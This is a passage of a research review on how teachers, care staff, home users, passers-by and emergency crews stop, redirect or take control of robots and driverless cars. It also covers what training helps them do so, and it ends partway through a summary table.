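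Like the researchers in the earlier trial, she guided the child rather than the robot. Of her 945 interactions in the robot sessions, 930 were with the pupil and none were with the robot alone. She told pupils to give just the number, because Pepper couldn't handle long sentences, and warned them that they had only one chance to answer. When Pepper lost track of a quiet pupil, she suggested clapping. Redirecting the robot through the pupils required her to know when it was listening and what it could understand.

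The teacher's interventions also had a drawback. She made 1,056 teaching moves in the robot sessions and 670 when a child played with another child, but in the robot sessions more of them went into keeping the conversation going and fewer into the maths. With two children, she asked them to explain their thinking. With the robot, she asked the pupil to say the number clearly, and after repeated misunderstandings she dictated the answer. This probably worked for the game, but the point of the game was for the pupil to do the explaining. Anyone counting successful interventions in a school has to decide whether to include cases like this.

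Some of what she told pupils, such as her advice about long sentences, would have improved their mental models of the robot, but her explanations of its lapses would not. She said that it was tired, or absent-minded before lunch. Pepper once turned right round in the middle of a conversation and faced the window. A pupil who believed her might wait for the robot to recover when it needed an adult to turn it back.

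One child found Pepper creepy and stayed at the edge of the range in which it recognised a conversation partner. Each time the child drifted out of range, the robot said goodbye and asked why the child was leaving, which made things worse. The teacher explained that Pepper thought the child was leaving, and encouraged the child to move closer. The researchers say that she behaved as a trusted adult would. But the range was pre-programmed, so she could more easily move the child than adjust the robot. A control to extend the range or pause the robot would have given her another option.

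The teacher working with Pepper was also better prepared than most. She had helped design the activity and had spent about 45 minutes with the robot on two earlier occasions. A technical facilitator from the research team stayed in the room, told her when Pepper was listening, and accounted for about a fifth of the adults' interactions with the pupils. Even so, some breakdowns of the robot or the game were hard to detect straight away. A teacher without this preparation and support would almost certainly do worse.

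### When an absent pupil is driving

Schools use telepresence robots, which are mobile screens and cameras that a person drives from a distance, so that children who are too ill to attend can take part in class. The pupil controls the robot while the teacher is responsible for the lesson. The teacher can ask the pupil to move the robot, but she can only move it herself by picking it up.

In *Robots for learning*, Ahumada-Newhart and Eccles (2025) interviewed 60 schoolteachers in the United States between 2016 and 2022, counting each teacher as one case. The teachers' pupils used the robots for daily lessons over long periods, though the study doesn't report how long each case lasted. One teacher refused to have the robot and two stopped using it. Of the 54 who talked about lecturing, 35 had interrupted the lesson to help with the robot.

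| Problem during lectures | Teachers | What one of them described |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil couldn't see | 20 | Taking the robot apart to get its tablet out and point it at the lab work |
| The pupil couldn't hear, or home noise came through | 10 | Adding a wireless speaker, which had connection problems, and then texting the pupil |
| The robot had trouble moving | 5 | Having somebody supervise it between classrooms |
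| None | 19 | |

Twenty-three teachers also rearranged their classrooms to prevent trouble, for example by marking the positions of the desks with tape so that the robot had a clear path. The robot still ran into desks when children pushed them off the lines. One teacher who liked to walk about stayed in one spot during lessons so that the pupil wouldn't have to keep moving the robot.

These figures come from interviews of 10 to 30 minutes, so they reflect which problems teachers remembered, not how often each one happened. Teachers who agreed to take a robot were probably also more patient with it than their colleagues would be. Even so, the interviews are the broadest evidence of what teachers do with a robot when no researcher is running it. Teachers mostly keep the lesson going by improvising, often with ordinary objects such as a phone or a roll of tape.

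*The accountability of movement in synchronous hybrid classroom interaction* (Jakonen and Rusk, 2025) analyses one university-level lesson in academic Swedish in Finland. The teacher and six students were in the room, and one student took part through a telepresence robot for the first time. She clicked on the place where she wanted the robot to go, but it swayed and turned the wrong way. She cancelled the command and clicked the left arrow 15 times to turn it manually.

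Nobody in the room could see the student's screen, so they saw only a robot wandering about. The teacher asked where she was heading and offered to lift the robot there. A few minutes later the student tried to turn the robot to see the slides, and it pushed two students' desks forward. "You moved our table," one of them told her, and she apologised, although she had only clicked an arrow. Jakonen and Rusk suggest that the teacher, when she moved the robot, had set it down too close to the desks for it to turn.

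After that, the teacher told the student to say where she wanted to go and they would move her. Later in the lesson the teacher picked the robot up without asking, before anything had gone wrong, and the student stopped trying to drive. Within about half an hour, moving the robot by hand had gone from a way of fixing problems to the normal way of getting around. This saved time, but the student could no longer move herself, which was the one thing the robot offered that an ordinary video call does not.

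Carrying a robot was unusual even among people new to the robots. In 15 hours of video from language classes in Finnish higher education, people carried one ten times, five of them in this lesson. Carrying also works only with a light robot. The one in this lesson was little more than a screen on a wheeled pole, whereas three adults could barely hold on to the humanoid in Cupertino.

### Approving an action before it happens

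In all these cases the adult reacted to something the robot had already done. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, tried a method called SPARC that lets a person step in earlier. The robot, a tutor for children, learns in stages to act alone.

1. A supervisor watches a child play a learning game and chooses what the robot should do or say.
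2. The robot learns from these choices and starts to propose actions of its own.
3. The supervisor accepts each proposal or cancels it before the robot carries it out.
4. As the proposals improve, the supervisor has less to correct and can pay more attention to the child.
5. Eventually the robot acts without a supervisor.

Children learned about food chains by moving animals around a screen to work out what eats what. The supervisor took no part in the game, so the child dealt only with the robot. The experiment compared a robot that the supervisor controlled, one that acted alone after learning from the supervisor, and a passive one. According to Senft's doctoral thesis, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (2018), the trained robot behaved much like the supervised one and led to similar educational outcomes. Children with either of these robots scored 10 to 30%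 better on measures of play than children with the passive one.

*LEADOR* (2021), a paper on designing social robots with the people who will use them, adds that the trained robot acted about as often as the supervisor had and picked up some of her timing. The supervisor also built a mental model of the robot while training it. Training is a promising way to learn what a robot will do, because the supervisor sees each move the robot proposes and can compare it with her own choice. The people who watched Spot at a crosswalk, by contrast, had to guess its next move from its body.

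This shows that a person can pass on a way of tutoring by supervising a robot, but it is weaker evidence about schoolteachers. In the SPARC literature, "teacher" means the person who trains the robot, whatever their job, and the supervisor had only one child and one robot to attend to. A schoolteacher would have to judge the robot's proposals while also teaching the rest of the class.

If a teacher cancels an action before the robot starts moving, stopping distance isn't a problem. But she still has to notice a bad proposal, and the robot needs a rule for what to do if she says nothing. If it treats silence as approval, a teacher who turns away to settle an argument approves everything it proposes in the meantime. If it treats silence as refusal, it stands idle while the child waits. Bad proposals become rarer as the robot improves, and people are poor at watching for rare events.

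Unlike other school studies, this method can also record occasions for intervention as a matter of course, because a robot that proposes actions can log every proposal and every cancellation. If an experienced teacher then marked the proposals that somebody should have cancelled, the researchers could calculate an intervention success rate. The published comparison instead covers how well the robot learned and how the children played.

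### A talking robot in the next room

Before language models, pupils quickly ran into the limits of a robot's conversation. An education professor and a graduate student took the robot Pepper to a public elementary and middle school in the United States, and the professor described the results in The Conversation. Pepper could answer "How old are you?" but not "What age are you?" Some pupils worked out that it had a fixed set of routines, while others kept talking to it as if to a person and became frustrated. A group of girls discovered that stroking its head made it say that it felt like a cat, and they stroked it repeatedly.

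The girls had found a reliable way to redirect the robot, but it was of little use in a lesson. The article doesn't report how many classes took part or for how long, and it describes no case of a teacher stepping in. It mentions that teachers were disappointed that Pepper couldn't bring them coffee.

A robot with a language model has no such obvious limits, and a teacher may leave it alone with a group of pupils. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (Sievers, 2025) describes three visits to one ninth-grade biology class of about 18 students in Germany. The robot, Pepper, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to compose replies from the class's own learning material. Groups of four or five spent about ten minutes with the robot in a separate room while the teacher stayed with the others. The paper does not describe any way for the teacher to follow or interrupt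 the conversation.

Pepper often misheard the students or treated a pause for thought as the end of a sentence. The students could notice these errors themselves, and they adapted by speaking loudly and without pauses. They were less likely to notice if Pepper got a fact about the nervous system wrong, because they were still learning the subject and the teacher was next door.

The robot's obvious failures didn't seem to make the students doubt it either. On the third visit, 18 students gave Pepper about 24 points out of 30 for competence. Half said it had conveyed the material appropriately, and the other half said it had partly done so. Sievers suspects that its subject knowledge mattered more to them than its hearing. That may be reasonable, since a person with poor hearing can be a good biologist. But the study didn't check whether Pepper's statements were correct, so the ratings can't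 show whether the students' trust was justified.

Pepper's best activity was a quiz in which it made statements about the lesson, some of them false, and the students had to say which were true. It worked well because the robot only had to understand short answers. However, it would have been the hardest activity for a teacher to supervise from the doorway, since a teacher who looked in and heard Pepper say something false couldn't have told whether it was a quiz question or a mistake.

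A written record would help with this. Pepper's tablet already displayed its words as it spoke, and the software sent the whole conversation to the language model with every request. A school could show this text on the teacher's own screen, with a button to pause the robot. But she would have to read the robot's conversation while leading a different one with the class. The text might be more useful after the lesson, when she could correct any mistakes with the whole class, but that would be too late if the robot had said something frightening to a child.

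Newer language models and better speech recognition would probably make both kinds of error less common, so teachers would get less practice at correcting them.

### Has anyone timed a teacher stopping a robot?

None of these studies timed a teacher stopping a robot or counted how many of a teacher's interventions worked. Serholt and colleagues counted the occasions on which the robot caused trouble, which is roughly how often an adult needed to step in, but the adults who helped were researchers. Ekström and colleagues observed a teacher and counted what she did, but not how often she needed to act or how many of her attempts succeeded. The two studies' figures come from different children and sessions, so they can't be combined into a rate.

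The transcript of the Finnish lesson gives the closest thing to a reaction time for a teacher. After the robot hit the desks, the students laughed for eight seconds. One of them then told the remote student what she had done, and she apologised. The teacher asked whether everything was okay only after this exchange. In the meantime, the remote student had clicked "park" several times, and a classmate had put a hand on the end of the desk that had moved. The robot had already stopped and nobody was in danger, so the teacher may have seen that there was nothing left to stop.

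That collision was the only physical incident that any of these studies examined closely. The robots mostly talked, and the harm they could do was to confuse or upset a child or waste a lesson. Many teachers may prefer robots like these. Schenk, Schiffer and Song (2025), in *Insights from Interviews with Teachers and Students*, gathered the views of 11 computer science teachers at a convention in Germany. The teachers favoured simple robots that stay in one place and said repeatedly that a robot should reduce their workload. If schools buy robots of that kind, teachers will need to pause and correct a conversation more than they will need an emergency stop.

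Researchers could learn something about that skill from video the Swedish and Finnish teams already have of robots failing in front of adults. They could time how long each adult took to respond and judge whether the response worked. To study robots that move among children, they would need new recordings, because the existing ones contain hardly any moments when a teacher had a reason to use a stop button.

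## How do care staff, home users and passers-by manage?

A teacher is clearly in charge of her classroom, even when someone else operates the robot, but in care homes, private homes and streets, the person nearest the robot may have no authority over it or no way to reach its controls. Researchers have mostly asked care staff what they would want, but have observed a few home users and passers-by with actual robots.

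### Who should control a robot in a care home?

*Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 15 studies of what nursing staff in long-term care for older people want from robots. In two of the studies, staff argued that they, rather than the residents, should have ultimate control over a robot, mainly to keep residents safe. In three others, staff were more concerned about residents' autonomy and dignity.

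This disagreement rests on little evidence. In one of the two studies where "staff" wanted control, the participants were nursing and medical students. More than half of the 15 studies included fewer than ten nursing staff. The two positions are also compatible, since a nurse can care about a resident's dignity and still want the final say over a machine that lifts the resident out of bed.

An emergency shut-off button came up in six of the 15 studies as a way to increase both autonomy and safety. Neither of the two studies that dealt exclusively with nursing staff was among the six, so some of the requests for a button may have come from residents, relatives or experts.

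A shut-off button could settle part of the dispute by letting residents stop a robot while staff decide which tasks it does. Staff in nine of the studies wanted help with physically demanding work such as bathing and moving residents, but a resident who stopped a robot halfway through a lift could be left hanging. A lifting robot would need a stop control that lowers the resident safely, and a member of staff beside it.

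These findings all describe what people said they wanted, because Trainum and colleagues excluded studies of robots in use. They cite an earlier review of 69 studies of robots in care homes. In 27 of those studies, the robots needed staff help to operate. Staff may often be close to the controls, but this doesn't show whether they could stop a robot in time. Homes that lock robots away give staff control in practice, whatever their policy. In one study, a staff member said expensive robots were often locked away when family and staff were unavailable, which was when residents needed them most.

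An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 nursing assistants at five care homes in Chengdu, China, for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*. Only four had used a robot, 12 had seen one at work, and 15 knew about robots only from the news or social media. One feared that a robot would ignore instructions and hurt a resident who was too slow to get out of the way. Another asked whether a robot would understand a man who says "sit down" when he wants to stand up.

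A third assistant said that a resident's wrong instruction might not matter if the robot was only fetching something, but could be disastrous in a more serious task. Her distinction is a good basis for sharing control. Residents could direct a robot that fetches a blanket, staff could direct one that touches people, and either group could stop either robot. Neither publication includes a test of this arrangement.

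An and colleagues report no requests from assistants for a shut-off button, but the assistants may still want one, since the seven main questions were broad and none was about stopping a robot. The assistants did ask for clear operating procedures, and one insisted on Chinese labels because staff would not understand English ones. People may recognise a large red button without a label, but they probably wouldn't recognise the controls for pausing or redirecting a robot.

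Staff are also less able to control a robot at night. One assistant said staff checked the rooms every two hours, and another said fewer staff were on duty than during the day. If a robot worked at the bedside between checks, the resident would be the only person near enough to stop it.

But residents who have a button may not use it. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) cites 2010 research in which many older people with alarm pendants did not press them in an emergency because they did not want to burden anyone. A stop button doesn't call anyone, so people may be less reluctant to press it. Some may press it too often, however. One of the Chengdu assistants described residents who lie awake and keep pressing the call bell.

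Staff could also hesitate for fear of being punished. One assistant said she and the colleague training her were fined for breaking a rule she had not known about. She wanted clear procedures before any robot arrived, so that staff would not have to rely on their own judgement. Someone with that experience might well leave a robot running despite her doubts unless the rules clearly allowed her to stop it.

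### A home user who cannot reach the button

In a private home, the person who most needs the robot may be the least able to press its stop button. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 39-year-old man with paralysed arms and legs who controlled a Stretch robot, a wheeled base with an arm and a gripper, in his home over 12 days. He wore a sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm to pick up the faint muscle signals produced when he tried to move his wrists, and software turned the attempted gestures into commands. He had never controlled a Stretch before, and he used it for 11 tasks, including drinking, wiping his face and fetching an energy drink from the kitchen.

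The robot's physical stop button is on its head, where a researcher or caregiver can press it. The man could not press it, but he and the robot had other ways to stop its movement.

| What stops the movement | Who or what acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxing his arms | The user | The software takes a moment to register it |
| A voice command that ends gesture control | The user | The software may mishear him |
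| The button on the robot's head | A researcher or caregiver | Somebody has to be close by |
| Motors that stop when they meet resistance | The robot | They react only after contact |
| A laser scanner that detects obstacles | The robot | It slows the wheels but not the arm |

Relaxing works much like letting go of a hold-to-run switch. For example, when the robot was following a planned route to another room, it moved only while the user signalled with a gesture.

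With the published settings, the software made a prediction about every 40 milliseconds and sent a command only if at least six of the last 11 predictions agreed. If all 11 show the "forward" gesture when he relaxes, six new predictions have to arrive before "forward" loses its majority, which takes roughly 0.24 seconds. His own reaction time adds to this delay.

The smoothing made the robot slightly slower to stop, but it cut the rate of false gestures from 8.3% to 0.5% for his right hand and from 4.2% to 0.1% for his left. The robot therefore rarely moved when he didn't want it to.

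He could also redirect the robot without stopping it. If he signalled a turn in the opposite direction to the planned route, the robot followed his command, and a signal to reverse overrode the plan completely. A separate voice-activated function lined the arm up with an object. The equation for this function adds the robot's own movement to his command, so relaxing his arms might not have stopped the robot while it was lining up.

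A steering error during the study caused the robot's arm and wrist to touch his torso, but they did not injure him. Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of injury to limits on the motors, which stop a joint when it meets resistance. His existing injury is clinically complete for sensation as well as movement, so he may not have felt the contact. A user like him depends on seeing the arm in time, either directly or through the robot's cameras.

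He became better at directing the robot as he learned its limits. The software once mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which delayed him by over a minute. He later placed objects where the camera could see them and asked for the "cup with lid" instead of the "cup". His time to fetch and drink from a cup without the automatic alignment fell by about 33 seconds a day over the second week. This is encouraging evidence that a newcomer can learn to redirect a robot at home, though it comes from one man with a researcher nearby.

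Yang and colleagues measured his speed, workload and opinion of the system, but not how often he needed to stop the robot or how quickly he did it. They report no safety-critical collisions. They say the reliability of voice control still needs testing, which matters because he could switch gesture control off only by voice. A caregiver in the next room could not reach the button on the robot's head as quickly as the researcher could.

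Other users with severe paralysis may control a robot with their eyes. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) had 24 people without disabilities wear gaze-tracking glasses. When a participant looked at a bottle, for example, a hidden experimenter started a program that made the robot arm pour a drink. One participant with robot experience said the emergency stop was badly placed. The researchers explain that it was too far from the participant, which would be a concern for future users.

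That is a single remark from a laboratory participant who could have walked to the button. Moving the button closer would help many people with limited movement, but someone who can move only her eyes needs a stop that works by gaze or another signal she can reliably produce.

Two participants were unsure whether the robot would stop if they looked away. If it did, it would halt whenever the user glanced at a visitor, but if it didn't, the user would need to know another command to stop it from, say, spilling a drink. Designers call the underlying difficulty the Midas touch problem, because a system that treats every look as a command will also act on looks that weren't meant as commands.

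Fischer-Janzen and colleagues also showed a video of the system in an online survey of people with severe motor disabilities, relatives and medical professionals. Of the 34 people in the analysis, 17 thought that they or the person they cared for could use it, three thought not, and 14 gave no answer. None of them mentioned that the robot might act on the wrong object, a worry that people who used it in the laboratory did raise. A family choosing a robot from a video could miss the same problem.

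A spoken stop suits some home users better. Meng and colleagues built a prototype robot dog companion for older people who live alone, which watches for signs of a fall. Saying "stop" halts its movement at any time but doesn't cancel an emergency alert, so someone lying on the floor can keep the robot away without calling off help. Cancelling the emergency takes two "reset" commands within ten seconds, so a single accidental word can't do it.

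The prototype has physical buttons for "help" and "OK" but none for "stop", and its speech recognition works only in English. A person who has had a stroke might not be able to say "stop" clearly enough for the robot to recognise it. One researcher performed all 25 physical trials, so the results show that the program followed its rules but not whether older people can use it. None of these three home projects studied anyone who had bought a robot and was living with it unaided.

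### Passers-by beside a stuck robot

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested whether strangers would help a delivery robot that could not decide what to do. From hiding, they drove a white box on wheels, about 60 centimetres high and labelled "on delivery", around a university campus in Sydney and controlled everything it did. It stopped at a puddle with leaves in it, as if unsure whether it could go on, and two lenses on top flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help, and could answer aloud.

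Passers-by helped on 29 occasions in 15.5 hours. The researchers also estimated how many people walked past each minute, so readers can work out roughly how rare helping was.

| Place | Hours | People walking past | Times somebody helped | Passers-by for each time somebody helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement outside a faculty building | 6.5 | about 2,850 | 14 | about 200 |
| Main pedestrian path | 5.5 | about 9,300 | 10 | about 930 |
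| Courtyard | 3.5 | about 1,050 | 5 | about 210 |

These estimates make help look rarer than it was, because the robot spent part of the time returning to its starting point and many people walked past without noticing it. The comparison between places is more informative, although conditions varied because the researchers added a waving flag and later a beep during the study. The main path had far more people than the other two places, but somebody helped there only about twice an hour, roughly as often as on the quieter pavement. Perhaps people there were hurrying to lectures, or each left the robot to somebody else.

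Researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it needed help but left it alone. Five of these thought that they shouldn't touch somebody else's property, and two of them were also afraid of breaking it. Three felt unqualified to help, and one assumed that the flag was a signal to university staff.

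An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that feeling unqualified may be common. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and Tomitsch, 2024), 17 people took turns playing a pedestrian and a stuck delivery robot, sitting in a cardboard box on wheels when they played the robot. Seven said they hesitated because they lacked expertise. Six worried about safety, including one who wondered whether the robot had a tiny fault or was "going to explode or something".

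The participants were robotics researchers, designers, and students of subjects such as human-robot interaction and urbanism. If people with that background feel unqualified when playing a pedestrian, the public may feel even less qualified. But the participants were acting out a scene and then explaining their behaviour, which can produce more reasons than people would think of on a real pavement.

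Most of these reasons concern permission more than ability. Pushing a small delivery robot out of a puddle takes no expertise. The robot could carry a notice telling passers-by that they may stop or move it, just as anyone may stop an escalator. That would address the worry about touching someone else's property, but not the fear of an explosion.

The campus experiment cannot show how well passers-by choose what to do, because the path was always safe, "keep going" was always the right answer, and a researcher drove the robot on after somebody helped. The robot was also standing still, and passers-by had plenty of time. They have fewer options when a robot is moving. Yu and colleagues mention a delivery robot that drove under police tape into a crime scene in September 2022 while confused onlookers watched. The only controls a stranger could reach on the campus robot were its microphone,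 which was useful once the lenses had opened, and its body, which two people pushed.

### When a driverless car is in the way

Driverless cars are too heavy for passers-by to push, and the people who most urgently need to move them are often police officers and firefighters. In July 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, called on developers to address a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. It had documented multiple cases of the cars driving into active emergency scenes or blocking ambulances and firefighters.

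When a driverless car has stopped in the wrong place, an emergency stop doesn't help, and somebody has to redirect it, usually by getting in and driving. *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (Machine Herald, 2026), an AI-written article, summarises a March TechCrunch investigation that found at least six emergencies in which police or firefighters had to drive Waymo robotaxis, including a mass shooting in Austin and a wildfire in California. The count includes only cars that somebody managed to drive, so it doesn't show how often crews tried and failed.

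Two cases in Texas show how much emergency workers' experience with driverless cars can vary. Texas Tribune reports that an Austin police officer took over a driverless car and drove it into a nearby garage within a minute and a half of arriving. City officials said their emergency crews are trained to deal with such cars. After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas in late May 2026, a driverless car held up rescuers for more than three minutes, Bensley reported for the news agency dpa. A deputy constable eventually drove it away. Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo* reports that he had never dealt with a driverless car and had no idea what to do.

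The two times are not directly comparable, because the Austin figure runs from the officer's arrival and the Dallas figure is the delay to the rescuers. Nor can the whole difference be put down to training, since the reports give too little detail about what each man had to do. Whether the Dallas intervention succeeded depends on the definition of "in time". The deputy constable did move the car, but three minutes is a long time when people may be trapped.

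Sometimes nobody can take over the car. Austin fire reports quoted in Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023) describe a collision involving a car from Cruise, another robotaxi company. Cruise's own employees could not switch the car to manual, and a tow truck had to come. Four days later, five Cruise cars got stuck at a crowded junction. Emergency crews called the company, took manual control and steered the cars out, which fire officials described as "not fast, but it worked."

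The procedures that companies give emergency crews also rely on a phone call. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) opens with a section on contacting the company. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* tells crews to ring and ask for the car to be immobilised, to chock the wheels, and never to assume that the car won't move. Chocks are a sensible second measure because they work even if nobody answers the phone, but they don't help a crew that needs the car moved off the road.

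Some emergency workers want a control that doesn't depend on the company. According to Citizen Portal, whose account of a California hearing appears to be computer-generated, one speaker called for a "public safety manual override option" that would let police, firefighters and paramedics move a driverless car without contacting a remote operator. The account also mentions cars blocking junctions for between 20 minutes and almost an hour. An override would save time, but a thief could use it too unless the car could recognise emergency workers, whereas a phone call lets the company check who is asking.

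Lawmakers began to respond in 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) analyses a bill that would set requirements for manual override systems, emergency procedures, remote staff and technicians who attend incidents. The state Senate passed the bill by 27 votes to 9 before the committee's 22 June hearing. Texas tightened its rules after the Dallas explosion, and Bensley reports that robotaxi fleets there will need licences and emergency response plans.

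Operators can probably measure how well this works better than police or journalists can. A company that takes emergency calls can record when each call came in, what the crew asked for and when the car moved. Those records, combined with crews' reports of cars they moved without calling the company or gave up on moving, would give a success rate for people who need to override a robot in a real emergency.

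## What training works, and how can it be tested?

Cases like that of the deputy constable in Dallas, who had never dealt with a driverless car, suggest a need for training but don't show what it should consist of. Researchers have studied or proposed four approaches for people with no robotics background: explaining how the robot works inside, helping people find the cause of a failure, teaching with contrasting examples, and letting people practise on failures. No trainee in the experiments described here was asked to stop a moving robot.

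### Explaining how the robot works

A person who knows how a robot decides what to do should be better at getting it to do the right thing. In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (2021), Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues tested this idea online with 81 people, who had to teach a simulated robot the names of three areas in a flat. For each area, they moved a figure into the robot's view, typed a command to make the robot follow, led it to that area, such as the kitchen, and typed that they had arrived.

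All participants first watched a video of about eight minutes on how the robot's control system worked. About half then watched a second video that went through the steps of the task, while the others programmed the same steps into the robot by filling in forms. About half of each group also saw a live display of the robot's sensor readings and which conditions for its next action were met.

| Training | People | Taught all three areas within 30 minutes |
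|---|---|---|
| Video of the steps | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Video of the steps, live display | 21 | 17 (81%) |
| Programming tutorial | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Programming tutorial, live display | 20 | 12 (60%) |

People who had only the programming tutorial scored 70% on questions about the robot's behaviours, the building blocks of its program. Those who had only the video of the steps scored 35%, about what guessing would produce with three possible answers per question. But the extra knowledge did not lead to more success. Of the 18 people who failed to teach the robot any areas, 14 had been given the tutorial, and some of them did not finish it in time.

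The live display looks more promising, although the gap between 17 out of 21 and 13 out of 20 could easily be due to chance. Many who failed had typed to the robot as if it were a chatbot, or had made it follow them but never told it they had arrived. They had watched or programmed those steps only minutes earlier, so the display may have worked mainly as a reminder.

Hindemith and colleagues nevertheless conclude that knowing how the robot works improves the interaction, because people who completed the task scored higher on the knowledge questions. This is weak evidence because the questions came after the task, so people who succeeded may have learned more from a robot that was doing what they wanted. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a better test, and in that comparison the training that taught people most did not help them succeed.

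*Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier online study with 122 people, measured whether participants could explain a robot's errors. They watched videos of failed attempts to teach a robot the word "cup". In one, the person turned the cup so that the robot's camera couldn't see the marker on it. In another, the person said "It is a cup" to a robot that recognized only "This is a cup".

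Neither an instruction video about the robot's parts nor a live display of its internal state alone improved people's explanations overall. People who had both explained significantly more errors than any other group, probably because the video told them what the display meant and the display showed them when that information was relevant. The best group in the 2021 experiment also had an explanation beforehand and a live display, without the added burden of programming.

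Engineers are not necessarily good at choosing what to explain. For *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023), Beierling, Richter and colleagues asked specialists to describe a robot's learning algorithm for lay people. Nine gave usable answers, and lay readers found unexplained and unfamiliar concepts in nearly all of them. The researchers propose keeping only the concepts that several experts mention, finding out what users already believe, and explaining the differences between the two. Before writing the training, a school could do a simple version of this by asking staff what they think the robot does.

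### Helping people find the cause

Another approach is to let people question the robot when something goes wrong. In *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models*, Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues tried this with 64 non-experts, who had to work out why a simulated robot had failed at a tabletop task. Some could ask it questions, some could see a visual explanation of its reasoning, some had both and some had neither. *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification*, a summary of the study, which used 12 failure scenarios, reports that people were more accurate when they could ask questions, with or without the visual explanation, than when they had no help.

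This measures whether people can work out why a robot is failing, which matters most when they need to redirect it. A waiter who learns that the robot can't see a glass tray can swap the tray. But if a robot is swinging its arms, training should teach people to stop it first and ask why afterwards.

A robot can also explain a problem before it fails. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared a system that explained failures afterwards with one that tracked a task's assumptions and warned people when one no longer held. People trusted the robot more and thought it more intelligent when it gave early warnings. These results reflect opinions of the robot, and extra trust could even make somebody slower to stop it. But a list of assumptions like the one LeMasurier and colleagues drew up would be useful training material. Staff who know that a delivery robot assumes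 a dry floor and an empty corridor know when to watch it closely.

### Teaching with contrasting examples

Demonstrations usually show a robot doing its job properly several times. Serena Booth, then a doctoral student at MIT, argues in *How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022) that people also need to see the robot make mistakes "to understand what the robot is not". She and her co-authors analysed 35 papers on people teaching robots, using two theories of how people learn concepts.

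According to one, people understand a new thing by comparing it with something familiar. A robot arm shaped like a human arm therefore misleads them if it doesn't move like one, and a trainer should suggest a better comparison. The other, variation theory, holds that people grasp a concept by seeing what changes and what stays the same. It has four steps, which a trainer could apply to a corridor robot that detects obstacles only above knee height:

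1. Repetition: the robot stops for a standing adult, several times.
2. Contrast: it fails to stop for a school bag on the floor in the same place.
3. Generalisation: it also fails to stop for a low stool, a coat and a cardboard cut-out of a crawling child.
4. Variation: the obstacle, the place and the lighting all change, and trainees predict each time whether it will stop.

Someone who saw only the first step could reasonably conclude that the robot stops for everything. The people who bet on a robot arm after two successes in a row had similar evidence.

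Research on learning in general supports the theories, but Booth and her co-authors did not test them on people learning about robots. She planned to rerun some of the older experiments with these changes. Until someone does, contrasting examples are a sensible way to design a demonstration, but the size of their effect is unknown.

### Practising on failures

The best evidence on practice comes from a study that used a simulated spacecraft. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students looked after a life-support system with the help of an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. They also had two small side tasks, so they could not watch the system all the time.

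All the students spent one session learning to find faults by hand. In a second session they trained with the aid, and the researchers warned them that it could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and an experimenter told them after each round how well they had done. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it twice failed to raise an alarm.

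| | Warned only | Warned and had met failures |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of the system per minute | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The gap at the first missed alarm is very large for a difference between two kinds of training, but the groups were small. In the warning-only group, 8 out of 10 people overlooked the fault, compared with 2 out of 11 in the other group. One student was excluded, which should leave 12 in the warning-only group, so two people are missing from the count without explanation. Even if both had noticed the fault, 8 out of 12 would have overlooked it.

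By the second missed alarm, the group that had only been warned was doing about as well as the other group. They had learned from one actual failure what they hadn't learned from the warning. That is fine in a simulation, but in a restaurant the first real failure may hurt somebody, so it's better for staff to experience a failure in training.

The benefit did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the experiment, the aid correctly raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and people who had practised on missed alarms were no better at catching the error. About a fifth of those who followed the bad advice had looked at all the information that contradicted it. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every automated function. Practising with a serving robot that doesn't stop for a chair probably won't help a waiter notice when a robot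 carries the wrong plate.

The study measured whether people acknowledged the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state. This shows roughly whether they noticed in time, but not whether they could intervene successfully. The students were also supervising a computer screen, and a dining room has many more distractions.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, is less optimistic. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, meaning too little checking of a system that usually works, and that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following bad automated advice. Both problems occur in experts as well as novices. This is compatible with Bahner's results if "simple practice" means more hours with a system that works. The practice that helped in Bahner's study included failures, and 2 people in 11 still overlooked the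 first one. The review also finds that complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention. A waiter who practises stopping a robot with nothing else to do is therefore practising an easier task than the one he will face.

| Approach | Main evidence | What improved | Successful stops measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how the robot works | 81 people, simulated robot | Knowledge, but not clearly task success | No |
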